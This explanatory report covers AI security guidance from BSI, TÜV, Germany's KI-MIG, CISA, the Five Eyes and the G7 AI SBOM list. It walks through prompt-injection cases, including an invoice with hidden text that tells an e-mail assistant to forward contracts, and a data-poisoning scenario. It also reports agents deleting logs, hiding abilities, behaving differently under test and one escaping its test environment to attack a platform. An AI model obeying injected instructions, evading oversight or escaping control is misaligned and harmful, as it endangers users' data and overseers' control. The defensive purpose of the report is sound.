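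Suppose a model examines photographs of skin for signs of cancer. The patients it will serve are 60% light-skinned, 30% medium and 10% dark, but the shares in the training images are 85%, 12% and 3%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the three gaps (25, 18 and 7 percentage points), or 25%. A quarter of the images would have to come from a different group for the shares to match.

The developer could weight the groups so that each image of dark skin counts about 3.3 times as much as it otherwise would (10% divided by 3%), which brings the weighted distance down to zero. But if there are 10,000 images in total, the model still learns from only 300 of dark skin, so an auditor should also check the number of images in each group. Someone must also decide how large a gap is acceptable, and that depends on how much a mistake would harm the patient.

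With QUAIDAL, BSI has moved somewhat beyond security in the narrow sense. AIC4 covered bias only where it affected information security, because BSI had no mandate to comment on ethics. QUAIDAL also covers discrimination, since the AI Act does. It treats resistance to manipulation as part of data quality too, because poor data can create opportunities for attackers.

European standards bodies are also developing a standard on data sets, prEN 18284. According to DIN, the project began in September 2024 and also includes metrics for representativeness and completeness. If it becomes a harmonised standard, following it will have a legal effect that following QUAIDAL does not have.

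### Catalogues for finance and the federal administration

BSI issued a public tender, *Projekt 587 TP 1*, for contractors to draw up and try out test criteria and methods for AI in finance. It published the resulting *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* on 2 June 2025, writing it in English to reach banks and insurers across the EU.

The catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy d-fine. For each criterion, BSI lists what an assessor should evaluate, suitable test methods, possible tools and related laws. The consultancy iason (2025) says BSI also linked each criterion to the relevant articles of the AI Act. An accompanying study shows how to apply the criteria to real uses of AI in finance.

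The second catalogue covers generative AI in the federal administration and is available only in German. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), by the German security consultancy usd, describes it as a non-binding guide to AI systems from development to decommissioning. The catalogue deals with risk analysis, documentation and regular reviews. BSI can set binding minimum standards for federal IT, but it did not use that power here.

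Nicole Trebel, a consultant at usd, recommended both catalogues as templates for internal rules but noted that they leave a lot to the user. Unlike some other security standards, they set no thresholds and prescribe no test methods. This is consistent with d-fine's summary, because BSI suggests test methods but does not require them. Two banks could use different tests for the same criterion and both consider it met. BSI says only that meeting the criteria is a "possible contribution" to complying with the AI Act.

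One of Trebel's colleagues reported in August 2025 that audits of this type were already under way in the financial sector. usd, which sells such audits and so has an interest in demand for them, gave no number. Banks also have to consider the views of their supervisor, BaFin. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, BaFin's separate, non-binding guidance on the IT risks of AI explains how AI fits into the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. BaFin can inspect banks, so its guidance may carry more weight in practice than BSI's catalogue.

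### A5, a general audit framework

usd's *A5* (2026) reported on 9 July that BSI had published a "community draft" of A5, the "AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture", in German and would take comments until 31 August. Readers had at least seven weeks to comment, compared with about 12 for the British draft code in 2024.

BSI wrote A5 for everyone along the AI supply chain, including providers, operators and people who oversee AI systems. The main difference from AIC4 is that the system does not have to run in the cloud. AIC4 already offered both criteria and an audit method for cloud services. usd describes A5 as BSI's first combination of the two for judging whether AI systems are trustworthy, which is true only of AI systems in general.

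The criteria published so far form a baseline module that does not depend on the technology or its use, so they would apply both to software that sorts job applications and to software that looks for faults in a power station. An auditor would need to learn only one set, and customers could compare reports more easily. However, the criteria are too general to limit how many faults the power station's software may miss. BSI would have to set that limit in a further module, or the company and its auditor would have to set it themselves.

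The audit method follows C5 and so uses ISAE 3000. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote ISAE 3000 for audits of anything other than past financial accounts. BDO's *ISAE 3000*, a guide by an audit firm, lists cloud services, sustainability and AI governance among its uses. It tells auditors how to work but contains no criteria for AI, which is the part BSI supplies. An audit typically goes like this:

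1. The company describes the system and its controls, meaning the measures it relies on. One control might be a rule that two employees must approve any new training data.
2. An auditor who is independent of the company compares the controls with the criteria and judges whether they would be adequate if they worked as described.
3. The auditor looks for evidence that they do work, for example by picking 30 batches of training data and checking for two approvals on each.
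4. The auditor writes a report with a conclusion and any shortcomings.

Under C5, a "type 1" report covers only the design of the controls on a particular date. For a "type 2" report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually of several months. Type 2 reports are especially useful for AI, because a developer may retrain a model many times after a type 1 audit.

ISAE 3000 also has two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the company meets the criteria in all material respects. For "limited assurance", the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. A customer who sees "audited under ISAE 3000" still needs to find out which level the auditor provided.

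The standard also requires BSI's criteria to be reliable, meaning that different auditors in similar circumstances should reach much the same result. This is easy if the criterion is whether a company keeps a list of its data sources. It is harder if the criterion is whether an image recogniser is robust, because one auditor may try a weak attack and pass the system, while another tries a strong one and fails it. BSI could specify the attack and the pass mark, but attackers would soon move on to other methods. It could also require only that the company tests for attacks and documents the results, as it largely did in AIC4. Auditors would then agree more often, but their reports would contain less information about the model.

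usd welcomed the open consultation and planned to take part. usd also offers AI audits and names A5 among the frameworks it uses for them, so auditors are bringing A5 to market as well as commenting on it.

### What the TÜV companies sell

The TÜV companies have developed their own certification programme for AI, the first they have run jointly. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published in *manage it*, reported on 27 November 2026 that they had completed the pilot phase and would begin regular operation in 2027. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of the state of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, which works in care.

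Customers can choose from three modules: AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance. How much evidence they must provide depends on how they use the system and how risky it is. The TÜV organisations drew up the criteria jointly, so the certificate is theirs, not BSI's. The certificate shows that a system passed, unlike an ISAE 3000 report, which sets out what the auditor examined and found and leaves the buyer to judge whether that is enough.

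The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) supports the programme with its own survey, in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary AI certificates important. Some 55% trusted independent testing organisations to examine AI reliably, and only 6% trusted the manufacturers. These figures suggest public demand, but respondents did not have to say what they would pay, and the association represents the companies that sell the certificates. In *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, the association and its AI laboratory also call for independent testing of the most advanced AI models and a binding international safety framework. More independent testing may improve safety, but it would also bring the association's members more work.

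### The KI-MIG of July 2026

The AI Act leaves each EU country to name the authorities that enforce it. Germany did so in the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an act dated 22 July and published six days later in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette. Its main part is the KI-MIG, a law on supervising the AI market and promoting innovation.

The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates energy and telecommunications networks, is the main market surveillance authority. It checks AI systems on sale or in use and can act against those that break the rules. BaFin does this for AI that banks and insurers use in regulated business. Authorities that already supervise products such as medical devices also supervise the AI connected with them. The act does not list BSI as an AI market surveillance authority, so BSI cannot use the powers of one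 to make a company change or withdraw a system.

In its *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), a statement for a Bundestag committee hearing on 23 March, BSI said it expected to write binding test specifications with the Federal Network Agency, authorise testing bodies for biometric systems and work on harmonised standards. The Bundestag amended the draft on 11 June, but the full list of amendments in the Bundesrat's *Gesetzesbeschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026) contains no change to Sections 3 and 10, which cover these tasks. Both sections became law as the government had drafted them. BSI's description still differs from the enacted text on two points.

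First, the act gives the tasks to the market surveillance authority that Germany must name under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, although BSI wrote as though they were its own. BSI carries them out until Germany names that authority, and will keep them only if Germany chooses it for the role.

The other difference is that Section 10 does not call the specifications binding. It provides for "gemeinsame Vorgaben", or joint specifications, for testing the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The word "Vorgaben" suggests that inspectors are supposed to follow them, but the specifications concern how authorities test, and the section places no new duty on companies. Companies' duties come from the AI Act itself. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be secure against attacks such as data poisoning and evasion, and Article 13 requires the instructions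 for use to state the level of cybersecurity the provider has tested.

If BSI learns, for example, that a program for sorting job applications obeys instructions hidden in applicants' CVs, it has to inform the responsible authority, in this case normally the Federal Network Agency. That agency decides whether to act, and its inspectors use the joint specifications to test the program. The agency then informs BSI of the result. BSI cannot insist on a particular outcome, though it still has its older power to warn the public about insecure products.

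The joint specifications do not apply to financial companies. BaFin writes separate ones for them, but it needs the agreement of the Federal Network Agency and, for now, BSI. Section 10 does not mention A5 or any of BSI's catalogues. BSI could still propose criteria from them for the joint specifications, which would then influence official inspections without a change in the law.

#### Biometrics and harmonised standards

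The enacted text confirms BSI's role in biometrics, subject to the same time limit. The AI Act requires an outside testing body to assess some biometric systems, a category that includes facial recognition, before the provider puts them on the market. Under Section 3, BSI decides whether such a body meets the requirements, authorises it and notifies the Commission and the other EU countries. The authorisation takes effect only if none of them objects. BSI can also limit its duration or attach conditions.

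In this role, BSI authorises the bodies that test biometric systems but does not test the systems itself. The act leaves the assessment and monitoring of those bodies to Germany's national accreditation body. A TÜV company that wanted to test biometric systems under the AI Act would currently need BSI's authorisation. The two sides had already worked together for years on how to audit AI.

A testing body that fails to give the notifying authority required information, for example about certificates it has refused, can be fined up to €50,000. The section on who can impose fines refers to the authority that Germany has yet to name and does not mention BSI's temporary role, so it is unclear whether BSI could impose such a fine in the meantime.

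Section 10 of the act also has BSI contribute to the European Commission's guidelines on cybersecurity for high-risk AI, to harmonised standards on the subject and to "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. It does not give BSI a vote or veto. The Federal Network Agency also has a mandate to work on technical standards for AI, so two agencies may represent Germany in this work.

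#### What the Bundestag added

The Bundestag's amendments have mostly minor effects on BSI. The act sets up a centre at the Federal Network Agency to help other authorities with difficult cases. BSI had expected to contribute expertise there, but the centre may decide whether to consult it. The Bundestag added the option of a committee on AI for federal and state authorities, including the authority to be named under the Cyber Resilience Act.

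It also created a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as systems that help control the electricity supply. The Federal Network Agency runs the register and may share entries with the AI market surveillance authorities, the Commission and other bodies with a role under the AI Act. The provision does not name BSI, even though BSI supervises the IT security of many operators of this infrastructure.

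The government must evaluate the new division of work within 18 months of the act taking effect, and again within three years. It must report the results to the Bundestag, and the second evaluation must take account of the views of companies, consumer organisations and civil-society groups.

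## US guidance and the agencies that write it

US government guidance on AI security comes mainly from CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops standards and ways of measuring technology. Private companies don't have to follow the guidance. CISA developed the 2023 guidelines with the NCSC and published a playbook on AI incidents in January 2025. It has since lost about a third of its staff, and it has no visible place in the task force that the White House set up in October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI.

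### A playbook for sharing information

CISA founded the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 to make plans and share information with companies, other US agencies and foreign partners. Membership is voluntary. JCDC.AI, the part that deals with AI, led the work on the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*.

CISA wrote the playbook for people who have found an attack or a weakness and must decide whom to tell. In it, CISA asks the JCDC's partners to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explains what it may do with that information.

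Suppose a retailer finds that hidden instructions in e-mails have made its customer-service assistant send order records to an outside address. The retailer could tell CISA the wording of the instructions, the address, the model's name and how it stopped the attack. Other companies may well use the same model, so a quick warning from CISA could spare them the same loss.

CISA held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an invented incident, and put the lessons into the playbook. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to learn what AI incidents involve that conventional ones don't. They looked for information worth sharing, rules for how companies and government should deal with each other, and work the two could do together.

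About 150 AI specialists from government, industry and foreign partners took part in the two exercises, according to Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time. Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) reports that Lisa Einstein, who became the agency's first chief AI officer in August 2024, had helped to run the first exercise. Such exercises are a good way to find out whether people know whom to call. They are a weaker test of whether a company would share embarrassing details about its own product in a real incident, because the participants have nothing to lose.

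#### Legal protection

A company that reports an attack may worry about lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these worries. The act lets businesses share threat information with each other and the government, and shields defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). It also protects companies from lawsuits over information shared as the act prescribes, exempts that information from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it. In return, companies have to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

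The protection covers only the sharing, so customers who lose money because the retailer secured the assistant badly can still sue. The act was written when a typical report contained a malicious internet address or a piece of harmful code. Its definitions probably cover the text of a prompt injection attack, but it is less clear that they cover an AI agent that caused damage without an attacker.

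The act expires in December 2026, according to Constantin. If Congress let it lapse, companies could keep sharing information, but their lawyers would have good reason to object.

#### Weak points in the collaborative

In June 2024, before the JCDC published the playbook, CISA's own Cybersecurity Advisory Committee called on the agency to overhaul the JCDC and concentrate on practical work with its partners, according to the Information Security Media Group, a trade publisher. The publisher also reported that participation in CISA's sharing of threat information had plummeted and that there was no strategy for recruiting members.

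Easterly promised regular updates to the playbook, but she left office with the Biden administration the same month. In 2025, the White House ordered a separate centre for sharing information about AI security. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, could describe only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

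Experts were still complaining about too little sharing in November 2026. For *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, brought together experts from government, industry and universities. Several named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. They were mainly discussing the use of AI to defend computer systems, so they were not judging the playbook, but GAO's 16 policy options include better sharing of threat information.

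### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

In April 2024, the NSA published advice on deploying AI systems securely. In May 2025, it published *AI Data Security*, on protecting the data that organisations use to train and operate AI systems. The next major subject of the guidance was AI agents.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). This guidance on AI agents comes from six agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. CISA and the NSA are the two US agencies, and the other four are the national cybersecurity agencies of the other members.

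All six agencies call themselves its authors. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's slightly reworded July edition, also refers to co-authors. However, the Australian government holds the copyright, and in a press release reprinted by Security on Screen as *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*, the NSA says it joined the Australians and other agencies in "co-sealing" the text. The Australians therefore probably led the work, and it is unclear how much of the text the Americans wrote.

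The agencies arranged their advice by the four stages of designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent, which are nearly the same as the stages in the 2023 guidelines. The agencies give more than 100 recommendations and state whether each stage matters most to developers, vendors or the organisations that operate agents. They do not rank the recommendations, so a small company has to work out for itself which to start with.

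#### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires. In the agencies' scenario, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to the finance system, e-mail and contracts. The company checks these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access through it. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few rights gets a more powerful program to act for them.

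Design and configuration risks come from putting a system together badly. In the second scenario, a customer-service agent checks only at start-up whether a scheduling component may use certain functions, so an attacker who later takes over the component can still use those functions. The company has also failed to separate its agents from each other, so the attacker can move on to those that handle bills and refunds.

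Behaviour risks concern what the agent itself does. An agent told to keep a system running as long as possible might meet that goal by switching off security updates, which require a restart. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and that agents may behave differently during testing. Their main scenario, however, involves an attacker, an employee outside the IT department who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it.

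In a system with several agents, the connections between them create structural risks. In one scenario, a small fault makes planning agents hand the same unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread because the agents trust each other. Checking each agent separately could miss the problem.

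Accountability risks appear when someone has to explain what happened. If three agents contributed to a wrong payment, it may be impossible to tell which one caused it. The logs are often long, repetitive and scattered over several systems. The same request can also lead to different actions on different days, which makes the mistake hard to reproduce.

The groups overlap a good deal. The purchasing scenario, for example, would fit at least three of them because it involves a compromised tool, permissions that nobody rechecked and misleading logs. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about a planned agent than for classifying incidents. The agencies give no figures on how often any of these problems occur.

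#### Misbehaviour without an attacker

The agencies went beyond the usual subject of security guidance, protection from attackers, by including behaviour risks. DSIT had kept safety out of the British code as a separate matter. The distinction between safety and security is hard to maintain for agents, since a company whose agent has switched off security updates is exposed whether or not an attacker caused it.

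The agencies still want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because they see AI systems as fundamentally IT systems. BSI puts more weight on how AI differs from other IT systems, but in practice the positions are fairly close. The six agencies acknowledge that rules made for human employees do not always work for AI agents, and that the relevant standards are immature.

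They also recommend evaluating agents continuously, but warn that present methods can miss critical problems, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation that follows this advice will know more about its agent but still cannot be confident that the agent is secure.

### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The agencies give their most restrictive advice in the introduction, where they say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. For example, a company that wants an agent to compile a weekly report might find that nobody reads the report and stop producing it.

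There is a good argument for this caution. If nobody can test an agent reliably, the safest way to limit the damage is to limit what it works on. A mistake in sorting public news articles does little harm, whatever the cause.

But the introduction's advice fits poorly with the rest of the text. The agencies begin by noting that agents are already used in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Many of their recommendations concern actions that are not low-risk, such as resetting systems and deleting critical records, and would be of little use to an organisation that strictly followed the introduction. In the conclusion, the agencies recommend deploying agents step by step, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier ones may follow.

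The passages may be consistent if the introduction is advice for now and the rest is advice for organisations that go further anyway. The agencies partly support this reading, since they ask organisations to put containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They do not say how to tell when that has happened.

The agencies also do not define a low-risk task. The closest they come is recommending that an agent's actions be classified by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether someone can reverse them. This works better for single actions than for whole jobs, because an ordinary office job includes both harmless and harmful actions. A later section covers whether organisations have followed the advice.

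### An office assistant with access to e-mail

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permissions, and warn that instructions in a phishing e-mail could get an agent to download malware. They recommend that a human approve any high-impact action before the agent carries it out, and give sending data out of the network as an example of an action that may need approval.

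Suppose a company wants an assistant to deal with a purchasing manager's e-mail. It could apply the recommendation as follows:

1. The company limits the assistant's access to the manager's own mailbox. Approval is a second line of defence, and it works better if the assistant can do less in the first place.
2. It lists what the assistant can do there and how bad a mistake would be. The manager can correct a draft or move a message back from the wrong folder. Nobody can recall a price list once it has gone to a competitor.
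3. It decides that the assistant may draft and file messages alone, but needs approval to send anything outside the company, delete a message permanently or set up automatic forwarding. The agencies are explicit that the designers or operators should make this decision, not the agent.
4. It puts the rule into ordinary software between the assistant and the mail server. If the rule were only an instruction to the language model, an attacker's text might persuade the model to ignore it.

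A message that looks like a supplier's invoice contains hidden text instructing the assistant to forward all contracts from the past year to an outside address. The assistant tries to send them. Because the recipient is outside the company, the software holds the outgoing message and shows the manager the address and the list of attachments. She refuses to send it. The agencies recommend giving priority to reviewing refusals like this one, so the company's security staff should look at the case, find the hidden text and search for it in other mailboxes.

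The attack succeeds against the model but fails to get the data out. The British code and EN 304 223 no longer describe this kind of protection explicitly.

If the assistant prepares 60 outside messages a day and the manager needs 20 seconds to approve each, she will spend 20 minutes a day on approvals and probably start to click without reading. The company could exempt addresses she has written to before, which would remove most of the approvals, but if an attacker had taken over a real supplier's account, messages to that account would then go out without her approval. The agencies note that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, but leave each organisation to decide how many approvals are too many.

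The assistant may not be acceptable under the agencies' own advice. A purchasing manager's mailbox contains prices, contracts and personal data, so working in it is hardly a "non-sensitive" task. On a strict reading, the company should limit the assistant to something like a shared mailbox for general enquiries. The approval rule makes using the assistant in the manager's mailbox safer, but not low-risk.

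Human approval has support elsewhere in the government. GAO includes it among its policy options, for consequential cybersecurity actions that an AI system initiates.

### New names and new authors

AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. That October, the NSA (2026), NIST's AI centre, CISA and others jointly issued voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, citing the growing use of the technology.

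The NSA's press release uses new names for two of the centres involved. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence".

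The new names can mislead because researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than people, while the NSA's "SI" includes the agents that organisations use today. "SI security" covers much the same subject as "AI security" did before, and the new names alone are not evidence that either centre has a new task.

The NSA's centre belongs to a signals-intelligence agency that aims much of its security advice at military systems and the companies that supply them. NIST's centre is part of a civilian agency with long experience of consulting industry and the public on technical documents. CISA's expertise comes from its work with the operators of power grids, water utilities and other critical infrastructure.

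CISA is still listed as a co-author on the guidance from May and October 2026. Its position has weakened mainly in that it has fewer people to do the work and less influence on the policy behind the guidance.

### CISA's losses since 2025

CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce between the beginning of 2025 and May 2026 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that more than a thousand people left, including many key experts in areas such as AI security. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Trump administration forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials.

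Trump's budget proposal for the following year would cut up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time posts, which Axios describes as another quarter of the staff. But if the thousand or so departures made up a third of the workforce, CISA had shrunk from about 3,000 people to about 2,000, and 766 is a quarter of the earlier number. The proposal therefore seems to count posts that were already empty, so fewer than 766 people might lose their jobs. Congress decides on the budget and may not adopt the cuts.

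At about the same time, CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. In October 2026 it published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services and reporting progress as it rebuilds (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

CISA's leadership vacancies matter for AI in particular. Einstein left in 2025, and by May 2026 the agency had not replaced her as chief AI officer. Trump's first choice for director withdrew, and CISA still had only an acting director, Nick Andersen. When Anthropic gave some government agencies early access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, CISA was not among the first to get it.

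An industry source told Axios that the cuts and the uncertainty had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. If that experience is common, it undermines the playbook, because a company that follows the instructions on what to report still needs an official who answers, understands the problem and has the authority to act on it.

CISA has also lost outside advice. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees. These included the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, which had urged the overhaul of the JCDC, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents. In March 2025, the department dissolved the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let officials and infrastructure operators discuss security in private. Companies could still talk to CISA, but through fewer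 established channels.

Axios reports that some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts.

### What CISA still does on AI

Andersen rejects the idea that CISA has become marginal. After Trump signed an executive order on AI security in 2026, Andersen told a conference that anyone who searched the order for CISA's name would "see us all over that". He has a point, because according to Cybersecurity Dive the order directs CISA to issue guidance to other agencies on using AI to secure their networks, and to help give states and operators such as rural hospitals access to security tools. Andersen also promised binding directives to federal agencies on vulnerabilities, the subject of Directive 26-04 of June 2026.

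The order also provides for the government to ask for early access to the most advanced models so it can test them for security risks. According to the Brennan Center, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury are jointly responsible for setting up the classified testing process. The center questions whether CISA is able to do its share.

CISA now helps with other work that it used to lead. Finding exploitable flaws and warning people about them has been one of its central tasks, but the order puts the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities and their fixes, with help from CISA. Before the order came out, one industry source described the agency to Axios as "at the table, not in the game".

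### The task force of October 2026

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Ferguson and Clayton lead it together, and also lists the vice president, the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI.

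The next day, Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen". Four weeks later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussion of the task force still left CISA out. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. Trump had named these operators among the groups the task force would consult, and CISA has dealt with them for years.

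The named members come from intelligence, defence, finance and consumer protection, which shows which officials the White House wanted to put in charge. None of them represents CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, although its staff could be contributing behind the scenes.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) describes a report that proposes a much larger role for CISA. The report urges the government to treat the AI industry as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. This would give AI companies access to a range of federal services and resources.

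The task force has meanwhile taken up the subject that CISA's playbook covers. At a meeting on 12 November, according to Constantin, Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The members also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Several companies disclosed similar cases only weeks or months after they happened.

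Those delays suggest that voluntary sharing had not worked well enough, though the playbook was written mainly with outside attackers in mind. The task force has 120 days from its announcement, until about early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities.

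## The G7 list of components for AI systems

On 12 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a voluntary list of 50 pieces of information to record about an AI system, from the model's name to the origin of its training data. BSI and Italy's national cybersecurity agency, ACN, led the work. The British code and EN 304 223 already require organisations to track their AI assets, and the G7 list gives more detail on what such a record could contain.

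### What an ordinary list of components misses

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. If someone discovers a flaw in a code library, a company can search its SBOMs to find out which of its programs contain that library.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the general guidance for all software, allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. Those files matter a great deal in an AI system, because two chatbots can run identical code and behave quite differently if their weights differ. An ordinary SBOM might list only the code and omit the weights.

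*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) says that ordinary SBOMs cannot properly describe datasets, trained models and fine-tuned versions, among other things. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset. It produces new weights that may keep the flaws of the old ones.

Outside services pose a separate problem because a company that rents a model over the internet never receives the model's files, and the provider may replace the model at any time. CISA acknowledges that SBOMs are harder to apply to cloud services, because the services change often and the provider and customer share responsibility for security.

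### From the shared vision to the Minimum Elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which dates from Italy's G7 presidency in 2024, brings together the heads of the national cybersecurity agencies. In Ottawa in May 2025, it endorsed a "Food for Thought" paper on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI, according to Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting*. The group published the paper in June as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper explained the purpose of an AI SBOM and sketched some "clusters", or groups of fields, but left the details for later.

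Experts from the G7 agencies worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026. They made decisions by consensus and changed, added and removed clusters. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group then published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* with the European Commission. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI credits ACN and BSI with negotiating the text and expects changes as AI develops.

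In August 2025, CISA asked the public to comment on a draft of its general SBOM guidance. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, criticises the G7 agencies for not building their list on similar community input.

### The seven clusters

| Cluster | Fields | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the SBOM, when, with which tool and in which format; the author's digital signature |
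| System properties | 9 | Name, producer, version and components of the whole system; how data flow through it; what it is for |
| Models | 13 | Name, version and producer of each model; hash of its files; architecture, training methods, limitations, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Name, content, hash and origin of each dataset; statistics, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of the hardware |
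| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, a contact file for reporting flaws, a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements, such as resistance to manipulation; operating figures, such as uptime |

Friedman and Leiserson count 48 fields, but the clusters contain 50. The agencies regard the fields as additions to an ordinary SBOM, because an AI system is also software. They consider all the clusters equally important except metadata, which describes the SBOM itself.

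The fields on models and datasets make up almost half of the list. Some have a single correct answer, such as a model's hash, while others need a paragraph or a link to a longer document, such as the description of how the model was trained.

The dataset fields are less carefully worked out than the model fields. Datasets lack the version, date and hash algorithm fields that models have. The field for dataset dependencies is also meant both to list the software used to create or maintain the dataset and to show whether the dataset derives from another one. The agencies' examples cover only the software.

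### A chatbot and a poisoned dataset

Suppose a company that makes heating systems has a chatbot for customers. It runs on a version of Qwen-7B, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The company fine-tuned the model on past support conversations and on RepairQA, a public collection of repair questions and answers. The chatbot also searches a database of product manuals and passes relevant extracts to the model.

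The company and RepairQA are invented. The details of Qwen-7B come from OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*. A shortened AI SBOM might look like this:

| Cluster | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author and date | The heating company, 2 March 2026 |
| System | Components | Fine-tuned model, manual database, search software |
| System | Data flow | Question to database, then to model, then answer to customer; an outside service translates foreign-language questions |
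| Models | Producer | Alibaba Cloud; the heating company for the fine-tuning |
| Models | Description | Answers questions about heating; derived from Qwen-7B, revision ef3c5c9 |
| Datasets | Pre-training data | Web texts, books and code; further details unknown |
| Datasets | Fine-tuning data 1 | Support conversations from the company's own records |
| Datasets | Fine-tuning data 2 | RepairQA, downloaded from a public website on 14 January 2026; hash begins 9c41 |
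| Infrastructure | Software | Machine-learning framework and its version |
| Security | Controls | Filter that blocks personal data in answers |
| Performance | Operating figures | Available 99.5% of the time |

In April, researchers discover that someone slipped 250 false entries into RepairQA in early January. A model trained on them gives customers a fraudster's phone number whenever they mention a certain error code. The researchers publish the hash of the poisoned file.

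The company searches its SBOMs for RepairQA and finds that the hashes match, so its model has learned from the poisoned file. An ordinary SBOM might have listed only the search software and the framework, neither of which has a fault, and someone would then have had to remember what the developers downloaded in January.

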